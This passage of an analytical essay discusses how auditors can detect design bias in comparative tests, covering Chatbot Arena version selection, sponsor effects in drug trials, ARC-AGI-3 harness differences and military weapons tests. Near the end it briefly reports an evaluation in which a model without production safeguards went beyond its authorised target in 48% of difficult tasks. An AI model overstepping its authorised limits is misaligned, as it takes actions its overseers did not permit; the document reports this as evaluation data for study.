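| Model version | How many versions did the developer test, and is the one entered the one on sale? | Log of all test runs, with an identifier for each version |

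### Operators who swap systems

An auditor can measure the effect of operators by having them swap systems. Suppose team X scores 70 with system A, and team Y scores 60 with system B. After the swap, the results look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Team X | 70 | 67 |
| Team Y | 63 | 60 |

Each team does 3 points better with A, and each system does 7 points better with team X. If the reference design calls for equally skilled operators, 7 points of A's original 10-point lead came from the test design. Half the operators should start with each system, because people learn the scenarios on the first attempt. If one team does better with A and the other with B, a buyer should give more weight to the team that resembles its own staff. Using experts, such as the former A-10 pilots who flew the F-35, is a fault only if the test's purpose calls for ordinary users.

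In most AI tests, the operators are the engineers who write the prompts and build the harness, and their work can substantially change the results. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested models from several companies on difficult medical cases, first with a minimal prompt and then inside a harness called MAI-DxO. The harness makes one model play five doctors, who debate which questions to ask and which tests to order. It raised the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. The gain for OpenAI's o3 was only about 3 points and not statistically significant, but the average cost of the medical tests it ordered fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

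This comparison fairly measures what the harness adds. But a developer that put its own model in such a harness and gave a rival's model the minimal prompt could gain a lead of around 11 points from preparation alone. The auditor should ask how many hours went into preparing each model, and rerun the rival's model with comparable preparation.

Developers rarely have to publish those hours. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to describe the prompts, tools, harness and resource limits, and they give an invented example of a good report in which six researchers worked for eight weeks. In a comparative test, an auditor needs the same information about the competitor, since a full account of the work on one system doesn't show whether the other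 got equal care.

### The physicians in Microsoft's study

Nori and colleagues also compared the AI systems with physicians. They used 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. Each case began with a two- or three-sentence summary. The participant then asked questions and ordered tests by text chat, and a language model with access to the full case supplied the findings. Another language model judged whether the final diagnosis was correct.

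| Participant | Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, minimal prompt | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. On average, they each completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes per case. The best of them got 41% right.

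The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the published AI figures cover all 304. This suspicious-looking mismatch didn't create the AI systems' lead, because the systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Higher spending doesn't explain the lead either, since the low-cost setting of MAI-DxO spent less per case than the physicians.

The restrictions on the physicians matter more. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The published cases are on the internet, where a physician might have found the answers. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". The risk of finding the answers is a good reason to keep physicians away from the journal's cases, but it doesn't justify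 withholding clinical guidelines, which contain no answers to particular cases.

The physicians also could not consult specialists, although the journal selects these unusual cases for their difficulty and a primary care physician would often refer them. Each physician worked alone, while MAI-DxO was built to imitate a panel of doctors, and its most accurate setting combined several such panels. The developers could use the other 248 cases while designing the system, but the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right. Although there was no time limit, the researchers asked the physicians to complete as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

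Nori and colleagues disclose most of this. They call the physicians' result a first-order approximation, note that doctors normally consult colleagues, textbooks and language models, and ask whether AI should compete against individual doctors or whole hospital teams. However, many readers will see only the abstract's claim that the system was four times as accurate as generalist physicians, and the abstract doesn't mention the ban on aids.

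We can't tell how much of the lead came from the study's design, because no group of physicians worked with their normal aids. The physicians would have needed another 60 percentage points to match the low-cost setting. Guidelines and textbooks alone seem unlikely to add that much, so MAI-DxO would probably still have beaten the generalists on these cases. Specialists might have closed much more of the gap. Although the fourfold figure is reasonable evidence of how the system compares with generalists working from memory, it is poor evidence of what a hospital would gain or lose by relying on it.

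A follow-up could give one group of physicians an offline library of textbooks and guidelines, and another group access to specialists. Unpublished cases would be better, because the physicians could then search freely. A clinic deciding whether to buy the system would instead want to compare physicians who use it with physicians who use their ordinary aids.

### A checklist for human baselines

The standard by McCaslin and colleagues, which they developed with 23 experts, asks three questions about a human baseline:

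1. Does the report describe the people in the sample and how the evaluators recruited them?
2. Does it give the people's scores and describe how their test differed from the AI's?
3. Does it describe how the evaluators elicited the people's performance?

Some developers claim that a model scores above the human average without saying how expert the humans were, so an auditor should ask. The auditor should also check the participants' pay, practice, time and permitted aids. People who earn the same whether they try or not may be as misleading a baseline as people without their usual tools. If there was no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

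McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that they grade the reporting, not the test. A developer could compare its model with tired students, describe them in full and satisfy every item on the list, so the auditor still has to compare the answers with the reference design. Disclosure alone would still be progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the standard, and found that developers included many details inconsistently and left a few out of every report.

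### The 27 private versions of Llama

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The operator turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, and also lets developers test unreleased models under false names and see the results privately.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these battles and 243 models. To find the private versions, they also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who they were. They attributed 10 private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested them in the weeks before it released Llama 4. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

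Counting models by their own answers about who built them is imprecise. Several of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from four or fewer answers, two of them from a single answer, and a model that another company had built on Llama could also identify itself as Llama. But the true count could also be higher, because the answers from 14 private models never identified a developer. Singh and colleagues also didn't have the private scores, so they could show that Meta could have picked the highest scorer, but not that it did.

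Picking the highest-scoring version can raise a published score in two ways. The chosen version may be better than the others, which is no problem if it is also the version on sale. It may also have drawn favourable questions and voters by chance. A measured score is the true score plus an error, and the highest of many measured scores usually has a positive error.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much testing several versions raises the best score by simulating versions whose scores varied around an average of 1,200. In their summary of findings, they report that ten versions raise the best score by about 100 points, but in their fuller description, they report that 20 versions raise it by about 50. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because more versions should produce a larger gain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations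 above the average, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. The best of 20 is about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of only about 27. The estimated gain therefore depends almost entirely on the spread that the researchers assume.

They also ran a live test, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, without telling the operator that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

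### The operator's reply

The operator, now called Arena, answered that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer that can keep the higher score still gains from the noise. If the intervals of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is roughly 11. Keeping the better of two identical copies would then add about 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 would add about 22.

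Arena estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that makes the same case, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between versions with luck. It also argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best version. This is a fair criticism of the 100-point figure, but a gain of 11 to 22 points is still enough to move a model past several close rivals until the new votes arrive.

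Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the researchers submitted their test models through Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard with the companies they criticise, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, but Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested private versions before their experiments. Neither stake affects the scores of the two identical copies, which both sides accept with minor differences.

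They also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from universities and concluded that only certain companies knew they could test several versions. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. But it promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests the earlier policy could have been clearer.

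A different fault had already come to light with Llama 4, when Meta entered a version on a leaderboard that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the leaderboard's operator as saying that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator also added the public version to the leaderboard. An auditor would find this problem by comparing the version identifier in the log of test runs with that of the released version.

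In its first public reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the operator said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the paper's point that a developer can test 27 versions and release the top scorer, which the rule allows.

### Changes to the leaderboard's policy

By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* stated that all developers may test multiple versions before release. If a developer had tested a model anonymously, the operator would mark its score as preliminary until the released model had collected enough fresh votes. Fresh votes are the right way to correct for a lucky score, because nobody used them to choose the version. In its reply, the operator had promised 2,000 fresh votes when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. The new rule covers every anonymously tested model but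 doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

Arena's April 2026 policy also lets developers list a model shortly before its public release. They must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they will release, and Arena will remove the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. These rules address the kind of confusion Llama 4 caused. Developers may still test several private versions and withdraw any of them before its score settles, though they can't stop the test of a public model. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tried.

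### How many hidden versions a lead could survive

Without that number, an auditor can't correct a published lead directly. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, turn the problem round and calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before its lead stopped being good evidence. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the published lead by its standard error. If the developer tried only one version, a result above about 1.64 counts as evidence of a real advantage at the 5% level.
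2. Assume that every hidden version is exactly as good as the competitor, so that any lead is luck. This is the assumption under which choosing the best version misleads most.
3. Divide the luck into a part that all the versions share and a part that belongs to each version alone. The shared part includes the competitor's own bad luck, which raises every version's lead at once.
4. Calculate how often the best of k versions would exceed the published lead by luck.
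5. Increase k until that chance passes 5%. The last value before it does is the number of hidden versions that the lead can survive.

The fourth step uses what statisticians call a one-factor formula, because a single factor, G, stands for all the shared luck:

chance = average over G of [1 − q(G)^k]

Here G is the luck that all k versions share, and q(G) is the chance, given G, that one version's lead is no larger than the published lead. Once G is fixed, the versions' remaining luck is independent, so the chance that all k leads are no larger than the published one is q(G)^k, and the chance that at least one is larger is 1 − q(G)^k. Averaging this last chance over G accounts for every possible amount of shared luck.

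A developer gains less from picking the best-scoring version when the versions are similar, because luck affects their scores in the same way. Suppose a lead is just large enough to pass the ordinary significance test, so that one version would exceed it by luck 5% of the time. If the luck of 27 versions were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded it would be 1 − 0.95^27, or 75%. If all 27 gave the same answers to the same questions, their scores would be identical and the chance would still be 5%.

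Real versions are partly similar, and Yang and Chen find that 27 of them are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. To count as evidence, the lead would have to be about 2.3 standard errors with 5 independent tries and 2.8 with 19. Because nobody outside the company knows how similar the versions are, the method repeats the calculation for a range of values and plots the results as a curve. In one example, a lead still counts as evidence with up to 17 hidden versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56.

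The calculation uses the lowest correlation between any two versions rather than the average. If a developer has 26 near-copies and one very different version, the average correlation is high, but the different version still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score. The two Aya scores show that even identical copies are partly separate tries in Chatbot Arena, because they face different questions and voters.

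The correlation must also be based on the score that decides the ranking, because other scores can give very different values. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between versions was about 0.90. When they averaged the two test scores equally, as the leaderboard does, it fell to 0.46, because GSM8K is smaller, has more random error and contributed 91% of the variation. It rose to 0.92 when they treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. An auditor should therefore decide how to define the correlation before looking at the disputed lead.

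### What the curve found, and where it stops

Yang and Chen applied the method to an older edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models by their average score on six tests. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than a neighbouring model from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tried only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. An auditor should therefore check the ordinary error bars before looking for hidden versions.

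The curve helps with the few remaining claims. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. In the simplest calculation, that lead survives 13 to 17 hidden versions, depending on the assumed correlation. For it to survive 27, every pair would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once the calculation allows for other quantities that come from the winner's own data. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena and is only a reference point here, because nobody has shown that this model's developer tried that many.

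The curve doesn't estimate how many versions a developer tried. A lead that would hold up only if the developer had tried three versions or fewer might come from a developer that tried one. Passing the test shows that at least one of the developer's versions is probably better than the competitor, though not necessarily the version it entered. Failing the test doesn't show that the competitor is as good.

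The curve also doesn't cover versions that a developer tuned on feedback from the benchmark. The calculation assumes a fixed set of candidates, but a developer that trains on data from earlier tests and then tests again is adding new ones. Chatbot Arena provides such data by sharing conversations from private tests with developers. When Singh and colleagues increased their own private versions from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Training on Arena data improved their model's results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions. Arena points out that a language model judges that test, so the figure doesn't show a gain of this size on the leaderboard.

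An auditor should therefore ask for the number of versions and a dated record showing that the developer fixed the list of versions before seeing any benchmark results. If the developer refuses, the auditor can test the released version on new questions, which gives a score that excludes the luck that helped this version get selected.

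## Comparing tests paid for or run by different parties

When several parties have tested the same two systems, A and B, an auditor can see whether the winner depends on who paid. This sponsor-swap check needs tests that A's maker paid for, tests that B's maker paid for and, if possible, tests by someone with no stake in either. If A is clearly better, it should usually win no matter who paid.

Suppose A leads by 8 points on average in the tests that A's maker paid for, and trails by 4 in those that B's maker paid for. If the real lead is t, and each maker's involvement adds the same amount b to its own product's side, then

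t + b = 8 and t − b = −4

so t is 2 points and b is 6. The neutral tests show whether it is reasonable to assume that b is the same for both. If A leads by 2 there as well, the two makers seem to favour themselves equally. If A leads by 7, B's maker is responsible for 11 of the 12 points between the two sponsors' results.

The check can reveal a pattern even when each test looks reasonable on its own. But b may not reflect a design advantage, because it also includes the effects of decisions made after a test, such as a company choosing not to publish a bad result.

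### The antipsychotic trials

Heres, Davis and colleagues applied the check to second-generation antipsychotics, which are newer drugs for schizophrenia, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). They found 42 reports of trials comparing these drugs with each other, 33 of them with company funding. They hid the doses and drug names in the abstracts, and two physicians who didn't know the sponsors judged which drug each abstract favoured.

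The physicians rated the abstracts of 30 of the company-funded trials and never disagreed about which drug an abstract favoured. In 27 (90%), it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid. The 90% figure describes how the abstracts summarised the findings and does not measure how much the drugs differed. The nine trials without company funding provided little neutral evidence because they had between 9 and 113 patients per group.

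Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for design choices that could have helped the sponsor. Dose was the clearest problem. A comparator can lose because patients get too much of it or too little. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that the best range for risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses raised the risk of movement-related side effects without working better. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, but competitors consistently used more, up to 12 mg in some. Several trials by olanzapine's competitors gave too little of it, stopping at 15 mg a day and so excluding the more effective dose of 20 mg.

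The speed of dose escalation also matters, because doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps, but not that of olanzapine. In a short trial, raising risperidone slowly may leave patients below the dose that works for much of the time, while raising it faster may cause more side effects.

Entry criteria can favour a newer drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when trials began to compare it with several newer drugs, so some patients had probably already tried it without success. Including these patients would put risperidone at a disadvantage, but reports seldom recorded whether the trial had excluded them.

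Sponsors could also favour their own drugs through the statistics and the wording of reports. In two trials, the sponsor's drug would have counted as equivalent if it achieved little more than 60% of the rival's effect. Some reports described favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, so an auditor should count trials rather than reports.

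Heres and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the design choices produced the wins. They call most of the problems subtle and don't accuse the sponsors of setting out to mislead. Their two reviewers knew who had paid for each trial and looked only for faults that could help the sponsor. An auditor should also record the choices that hurt the sponsor's drug, as in the audit of the F-35 test.

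### Olanzapine against risperidone

Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch* describes a dispute between Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, and Janssen, which makes risperidone. In 1996 Lilly presented a 28-week trial in which olanzapine did better on some measures. More olanzapine patients completed the trial (57.6%, against 47.3% on risperidone), and fewer had movement-related side effects. Janssen issued a critical press statement the next day and then ran its own trial. It reported that, after eight weeks of treatment, risperidone was better for hallucinations, delusions, anxiety and depression.

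The table compares the permitted daily doses with the ranges in an American Psychiatric Association guideline, which Heres and colleagues used as their reference.

| Drug and maker | Guideline | Lilly's trial | Janssen's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine (Lilly) | 10–30 mg | 10–20 mg | 5–20 mg |
| Risperidone (Janssen) | 2–8 mg | 4–12 mg | 2–6 mg |

Each company kept doses of its own drug within the guideline range but allowed doses of its rival's drug outside it. The guideline dates from 2004, so neither company could have consulted it. Janssen's low minimum dose of olanzapine would also not have put the drug at a disadvantage if doctors rarely prescribed less than 10 mg.

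Janssen objected that Lilly's doses of risperidone were above the American average of about 4.7 mg a day, and that the data therefore "lack clinical relevance". Lilly replied that its range followed the approved label and that doctors could adjust the dose. It added that patients' usual dose averaged 7.2 mg, comparable to the dose in several trials that had helped risperidone reach the US market.

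That reply shows that Lilly had a respectable reason for the dose range and that Janssen had benefited from similar doses, but it doesn't answer the objection. A doctor choosing between the drugs needed to know how risperidone performed at the dose patients normally got, and 7.2 mg is about 50% higher than that. Janssen's trial, which had a lower maximum dose, found similarly low rates of movement-related side effects on both drugs, which fits the idea that dose caused the difference in Lilly's trial.

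Janssen also complained that Lilly had used a one-sided statistical test, which could show that olanzapine was at least as good as risperidone but not that risperidone was better. Lilly said it had used that test for only one measure. The objection to the test seems weaker than the one about dose, because the other measures could have shown an advantage for risperidone.

Nobody can tell from these two trials how much of the reversal came from dose. Comparing Lilly's patients on low and high doses of risperidone wouldn't settle it, because doctors tend to raise the dose for patients who aren't improving. A new trial would have to assign the dose at random. Heres and colleagues suggest preventing such disputes by asking the rival manufacturer to propose the dose range and escalation schedule for its own drug.

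### Olanzapine as the tested drug and as the comparator

Lilly's and Janssen's trials also differed in length and in how ill the patients were. Rotella, Falone and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of differences in trial design on estimates of efficacy*, examined whether such differences make olanzapine look better in trials where it is the drug under investigation than in trials where it is the comparator. They combined 13 trials of the first kind with 12 of the second. The outcome was the change in patients' PANSS scores, where higher scores mean worse symptoms of schizophrenia.

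Patients on olanzapine improved more when it was the drug under investigation than when it was the comparison drug. The difference was about 10 points without the two unsponsored trials. The trials investigating olanzapine also lasted longer, averaging 22 weeks against 12, and enrolled sicker patients. The difference remained significant after Rotella and colleagues adjusted for publication year, but not after they adjusted for how severe symptoms were at the start or for trial length. They conclude that severity and length explain the difference.

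The study is not a sponsor-swap check, for two reasons. First, it measured how much patients on olanzapine improved, not how much more they improved than patients on the rival drug. If a trial enrols sicker patients, patients on both drugs may improve more, which leaves olanzapine's lead unchanged. Second, the rival drugs differed between the two groups of trials. Seven of the 13 trials with olanzapine as the investigated drug compared it with an older generation of drugs, and only risperidone, ziprasidone and aripiprazole appear as rivals in both groups.

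The adjustment doesn't rule out bias by sponsors either. A sponsor chooses how long a trial runs and whom to enrol, and may use these choices to favour its drug. Rotella and colleagues partly accept this, since they suggest that a company hoping to show superiority might enrol sicker patients to magnify the difference.

A difference that loses statistical significance may still be real, especially with only 25 trials. With each trial weighted equally, patients started about 8.5 points worse when olanzapine was the drug under investigation. For starting severity alone to explain a 10-point difference in improvement, each extra point of severity would have to add more than one point of improvement. That seems unlikely, so trial length or something else probably contributed.

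### Statins and the wider medical record

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined whether results favoured the sponsor in 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Companies had funded 95 of them. The paper defined the test drug as the newer statin in trials comparing two statins, and as the statin in trials comparing one with another kind of drug. Among the company-funded trials, when the test drug's maker funded the trial, the odds of a significant result in that drug's favour were about 20 times as high, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as high.

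The first figure, an odds ratio of 20, means that if the test drug won 20% of the trials that other companies funded, it would win 83% of those its own maker funded. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide, from 4 to 93 for results and from 7 to 168 for conclusions, so the exact figures mean little, but even the lower ends are large effects.

The study found no clear difference, however, between company-funded trials as a whole and all the rest. The companies on the two sides probably biased results in opposite directions, which would hide the effect when their trials were grouped into a single "industry" category. An auditor who checks only whether a company paid may therefore miss a bias that is obvious when trials are separated by which company paid. Unequal doses are one possible cause. The study cites a review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared non-equivalent doses.

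Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review last updated in 2017, covers 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. They did about as well on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because companies and public funders may test different drugs against different rivals.

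### Better drugs and missing trials

Companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already have reason to think are better. This could explain why company-sponsored drugs win more often in general, but it can't easily explain why the winner between the same two drugs changes depending on which company pays. Comparing trials of the same two drugs paid for by different companies therefore tests this explanation.

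*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares the results of 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics by who funded them. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole set, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial, when its maker was involved. Companies also chose better drugs to test and weaker drugs to test them against, but those choices don't explain the 49% difference.

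The effect was larger when company-sponsored trials were compared with each other (83%) than when they were compared with unsponsored trials (39%). The statin study found the same pattern.

Unpublished results are the other main explanation. Suppose drugs A and B are equally good and each maker runs ten fair trials. By chance, each maker's drug wins about five of them. If both companies publish only the trials their own drug won, the sponsor's drug wins every published trial, even though no trial's design favoured either drug.

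To test this, an auditor compares the published trials with a list of all the trials companies started. Regulators and research ethics committees hold such records. The James Lind Library describes a comparison of 274 trial protocols from a Danish ethics committee with the later reports. Whether researchers reported an outcome depended partly on its statistical significance, and they denied suppressing data despite clear evidence that they had.

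When Oostrom added unpublished trials, most of the sponsor effect disappeared. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, though other rules and habits were changing at the same time. Trials of the same pair of drugs with different sponsors were similar in length, dose, size and how ill the patients were, and adjusting for these features barely changed the effect.

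These findings weaken the antipsychotic pattern as evidence of skewed design. They don't rule skewed design out, because the data did not include many of the features that worried Heres and colleagues, such as how patients had responded to earlier drugs. About three quarters of the data also came from antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Still, an auditor who finds that the winner changes with the sponsor should look for missing tests before blaming the design.

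### The check on AI scores

AI evaluators can test the effect of design more directly, because they can change one thing and rerun the model. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million, while a run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

The ARC-AGI-3 case began with an objection similar to Janssen's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations. With those two settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

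OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for two harnesses on games that are not fully public. The Standard harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the context management designed by the model's developer.

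| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Neither a larger budget nor a change of tester explains this, since the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every setting and ARC Prize published both sets of results.

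ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. A buyer who prefers the Provider Adapter score because it matches how the model will be used should make sure any rival's model gets its own adapter. This is like asking the other manufacturer to suggest the dose. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

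Labels matter because readers compare scores across tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9%, and many people, including TNW in its launch coverage, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points instead of 92.1. If the Standard harness is the reference design, the other 37.2 points are a design advantage.

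For a full sponsor-swap check on two AI models, an auditor would collect each developer's scores for both models and compare them with an independent tester's. The scores a company publishes for its rival's model are especially useful, because the company would gain from setting that model up carelessly. If those scores match the independent ones, the company probably didn't handicap the rival in that run. The auditor should also ask which benchmarks and model versions each developer tried but left out, since these are the equivalent of unpublished trials.

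Agreement between testers does not show that a test is fair if they all used the same design. An independent tester who uses the developer's tasks, harness and budget will reproduce any advantage the design gives one system, along with the score. For example, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It reports that Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, in 48%. Rerunning that evaluation would let an outsider check OpenAI's measurements. To check the design, the outsider would have to write new tasks for the same behaviour and see whether Astra still did better.

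## Telling a deliberate choice from a constraint or an accident

A test design that favours one system can be deliberate, or it can result from a closed test range, a small budget or an old habit. An auditor has reason to suspect intent when the winner changes with the sponsor. However, the scores look the same whatever the cause, so the auditor has to judge intent mostly from dates, drafts and letters.

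### A scale from weak to strong

| Evidence of intent, weakest first | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Several design choices favour the same system | One constraint forced several of the choices |
| The testers changed the design after early results | The early runs exposed a fault in the test |
| The testers turned down a fairer design that they could afford | They doubted that it would work |
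| The testers gave a false reason for a choice | They were hiding a mistake or a delay |
| Someone told the testers in writing to favour one system | The quotation leaves out its context |

Evidence points to intent only if it turns up more often in rigged tests than in honest ones. Suppose an auditor thinks that one test in ten is rigged, and that testers change the design after seeing early results in 60% of rigged tests and 20% of honest ones. Finding such a change triples the odds of rigging from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability is still only 25%. A genuine written order to favour one system would almost never turn up in an honest test, so it could be enough on its own to show intent.

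Several design choices that favour the same system are weak evidence of intent because they often share a cause. In a hypothetical test, seven of eight design choices favour system A. If each choice were an independent coin toss, at least seven would favour A only 3.5% of the time. But if a single safety rule forced four of those seven, the four count as one. That leaves five independent choices, four of which favour A. With five coin tosses, at least four would favour A 19% of the time.

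When testers change a design, the auditor needs to know what they had learned by then. In the small-bomb competition described in the opening section, an Air Force document listed the moving-target phase as a weakness for Boeing four months before the Air Force deleted it. The evidence is weaker for the Army's contest to replace its M4 carbine, which the Army cancelled in 2013. The Washington Times (2014) reports that the Army cited a finding by the Pentagon's Inspector General that improvements to the M4 had made the contest unnecessary. Senator Tom Coburn objected that the Inspector General had ignored tests in which the M4 finished last in extreme dust. Those tests may show that cancelling was unwise, but showing intent would require evidence that officials cancelled because they expected the M4 to lose.

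A rejected alternative is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a poor design alone, because it shows that the testers knew of a better option. The auditor should look for the draft of that alternative, its estimated cost, and the reason given at the time for rejecting it.

### When a constraint was real

Safety rules can keep troops off a range, a tight budget can reduce the number of runs, and missing equipment can make a measurement impossible. An auditor can check a claimed constraint by asking when the testers first recorded it, who imposed it, and whether they changed the design once the constraint ended.

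A test of the F-22 fighter passes this check fairly well. DOT&E's *F-22A*, an entry in the Pentagon test office's annual report for 2022, covers 286 sorties that the Air Force flew to test an update. A new system for recording flight data was late, so the testers could assess the new software and hardware but could not fully assess how well the aircraft performed whole missions. The office calls this "a known limitation prior to test plan approval", so the explanation predates the results. The plan for the next update includes the missing system.

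The same test had a second constraint, which the testers didn't control. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation, had barred the F-22 from transmitting over Link 16, a military data link, so the testers couldn't evaluate one of the update's main features. An outsider could confirm the ban with the regulator.

The F-22 had no rival in this test, but in a comparative test a genuine constraint could still make the design favour one system. If officials knew about the constraint early, that can count against them, because they could have waited for the equipment. Officials who cite a constraint to explain why they didn't measure something still have to explain why they went ahead with the test.

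Sometimes the constraint comes from the system under test. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* describes an Army intelligence system that was due for a field test in June 2021, which the Army expected to supply performance figures using realistic data on a realistic network. But the system was immature and the preparations weren't finished, so the office that managed the program ran an easier laboratory test with a small sample of data instead. The delay was real, and the office need not have been hiding anything, but if a competitor had gone through the field test, the difference would have favoured DCGS-A.

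### The Army's rifle tests of 1962–63

In 1957 the US Army adopted the M14, a heavy rifle that fired the standard NATO cartridge. At about the same time, Armalite, a private company, designed the AR-15, which later became the M16. It was lighter and fired a smaller, faster bullet. The US Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) describes early tests in which the AR-15 did well. In one experiment, squads of five to seven men with AR-15s were as effective as squads of ten with M14s.

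The Army had faced accusations of rigging before. When it tested the new Johnson rifle against its own M1 Garand in 1940, the Johnson's supporters said the tests favoured the Garand. The panel answers that the Johnson was almost untried, while engineers had been correcting the Garand for years and more than 50,000 were already in use. The panel was defending its own service, but that head start could explain the result without any rigging.

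In October 1962 the Secretary of Defense asked the Army how the M14, the AR-15 and the Soviet AK-47 compared. The Army rated the M14 better than the AR-15 in penetration, night firing and reliability, and the AR-15 better in automatic fire and ease of carrying. The evaluators thought the AR-15's faults in night firing and reliability were easy to correct.

On 21 December, shortly before the evaluation was complete, the Secretary of the Army ordered the Inspector General to find out whether it was fair. The U.S. Army panel found no document that explained why. The Inspector General reported in March 1963:

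- The instructions for the tests, the conditions, the conduct of the tests and the recording of the data were fair and impartial.
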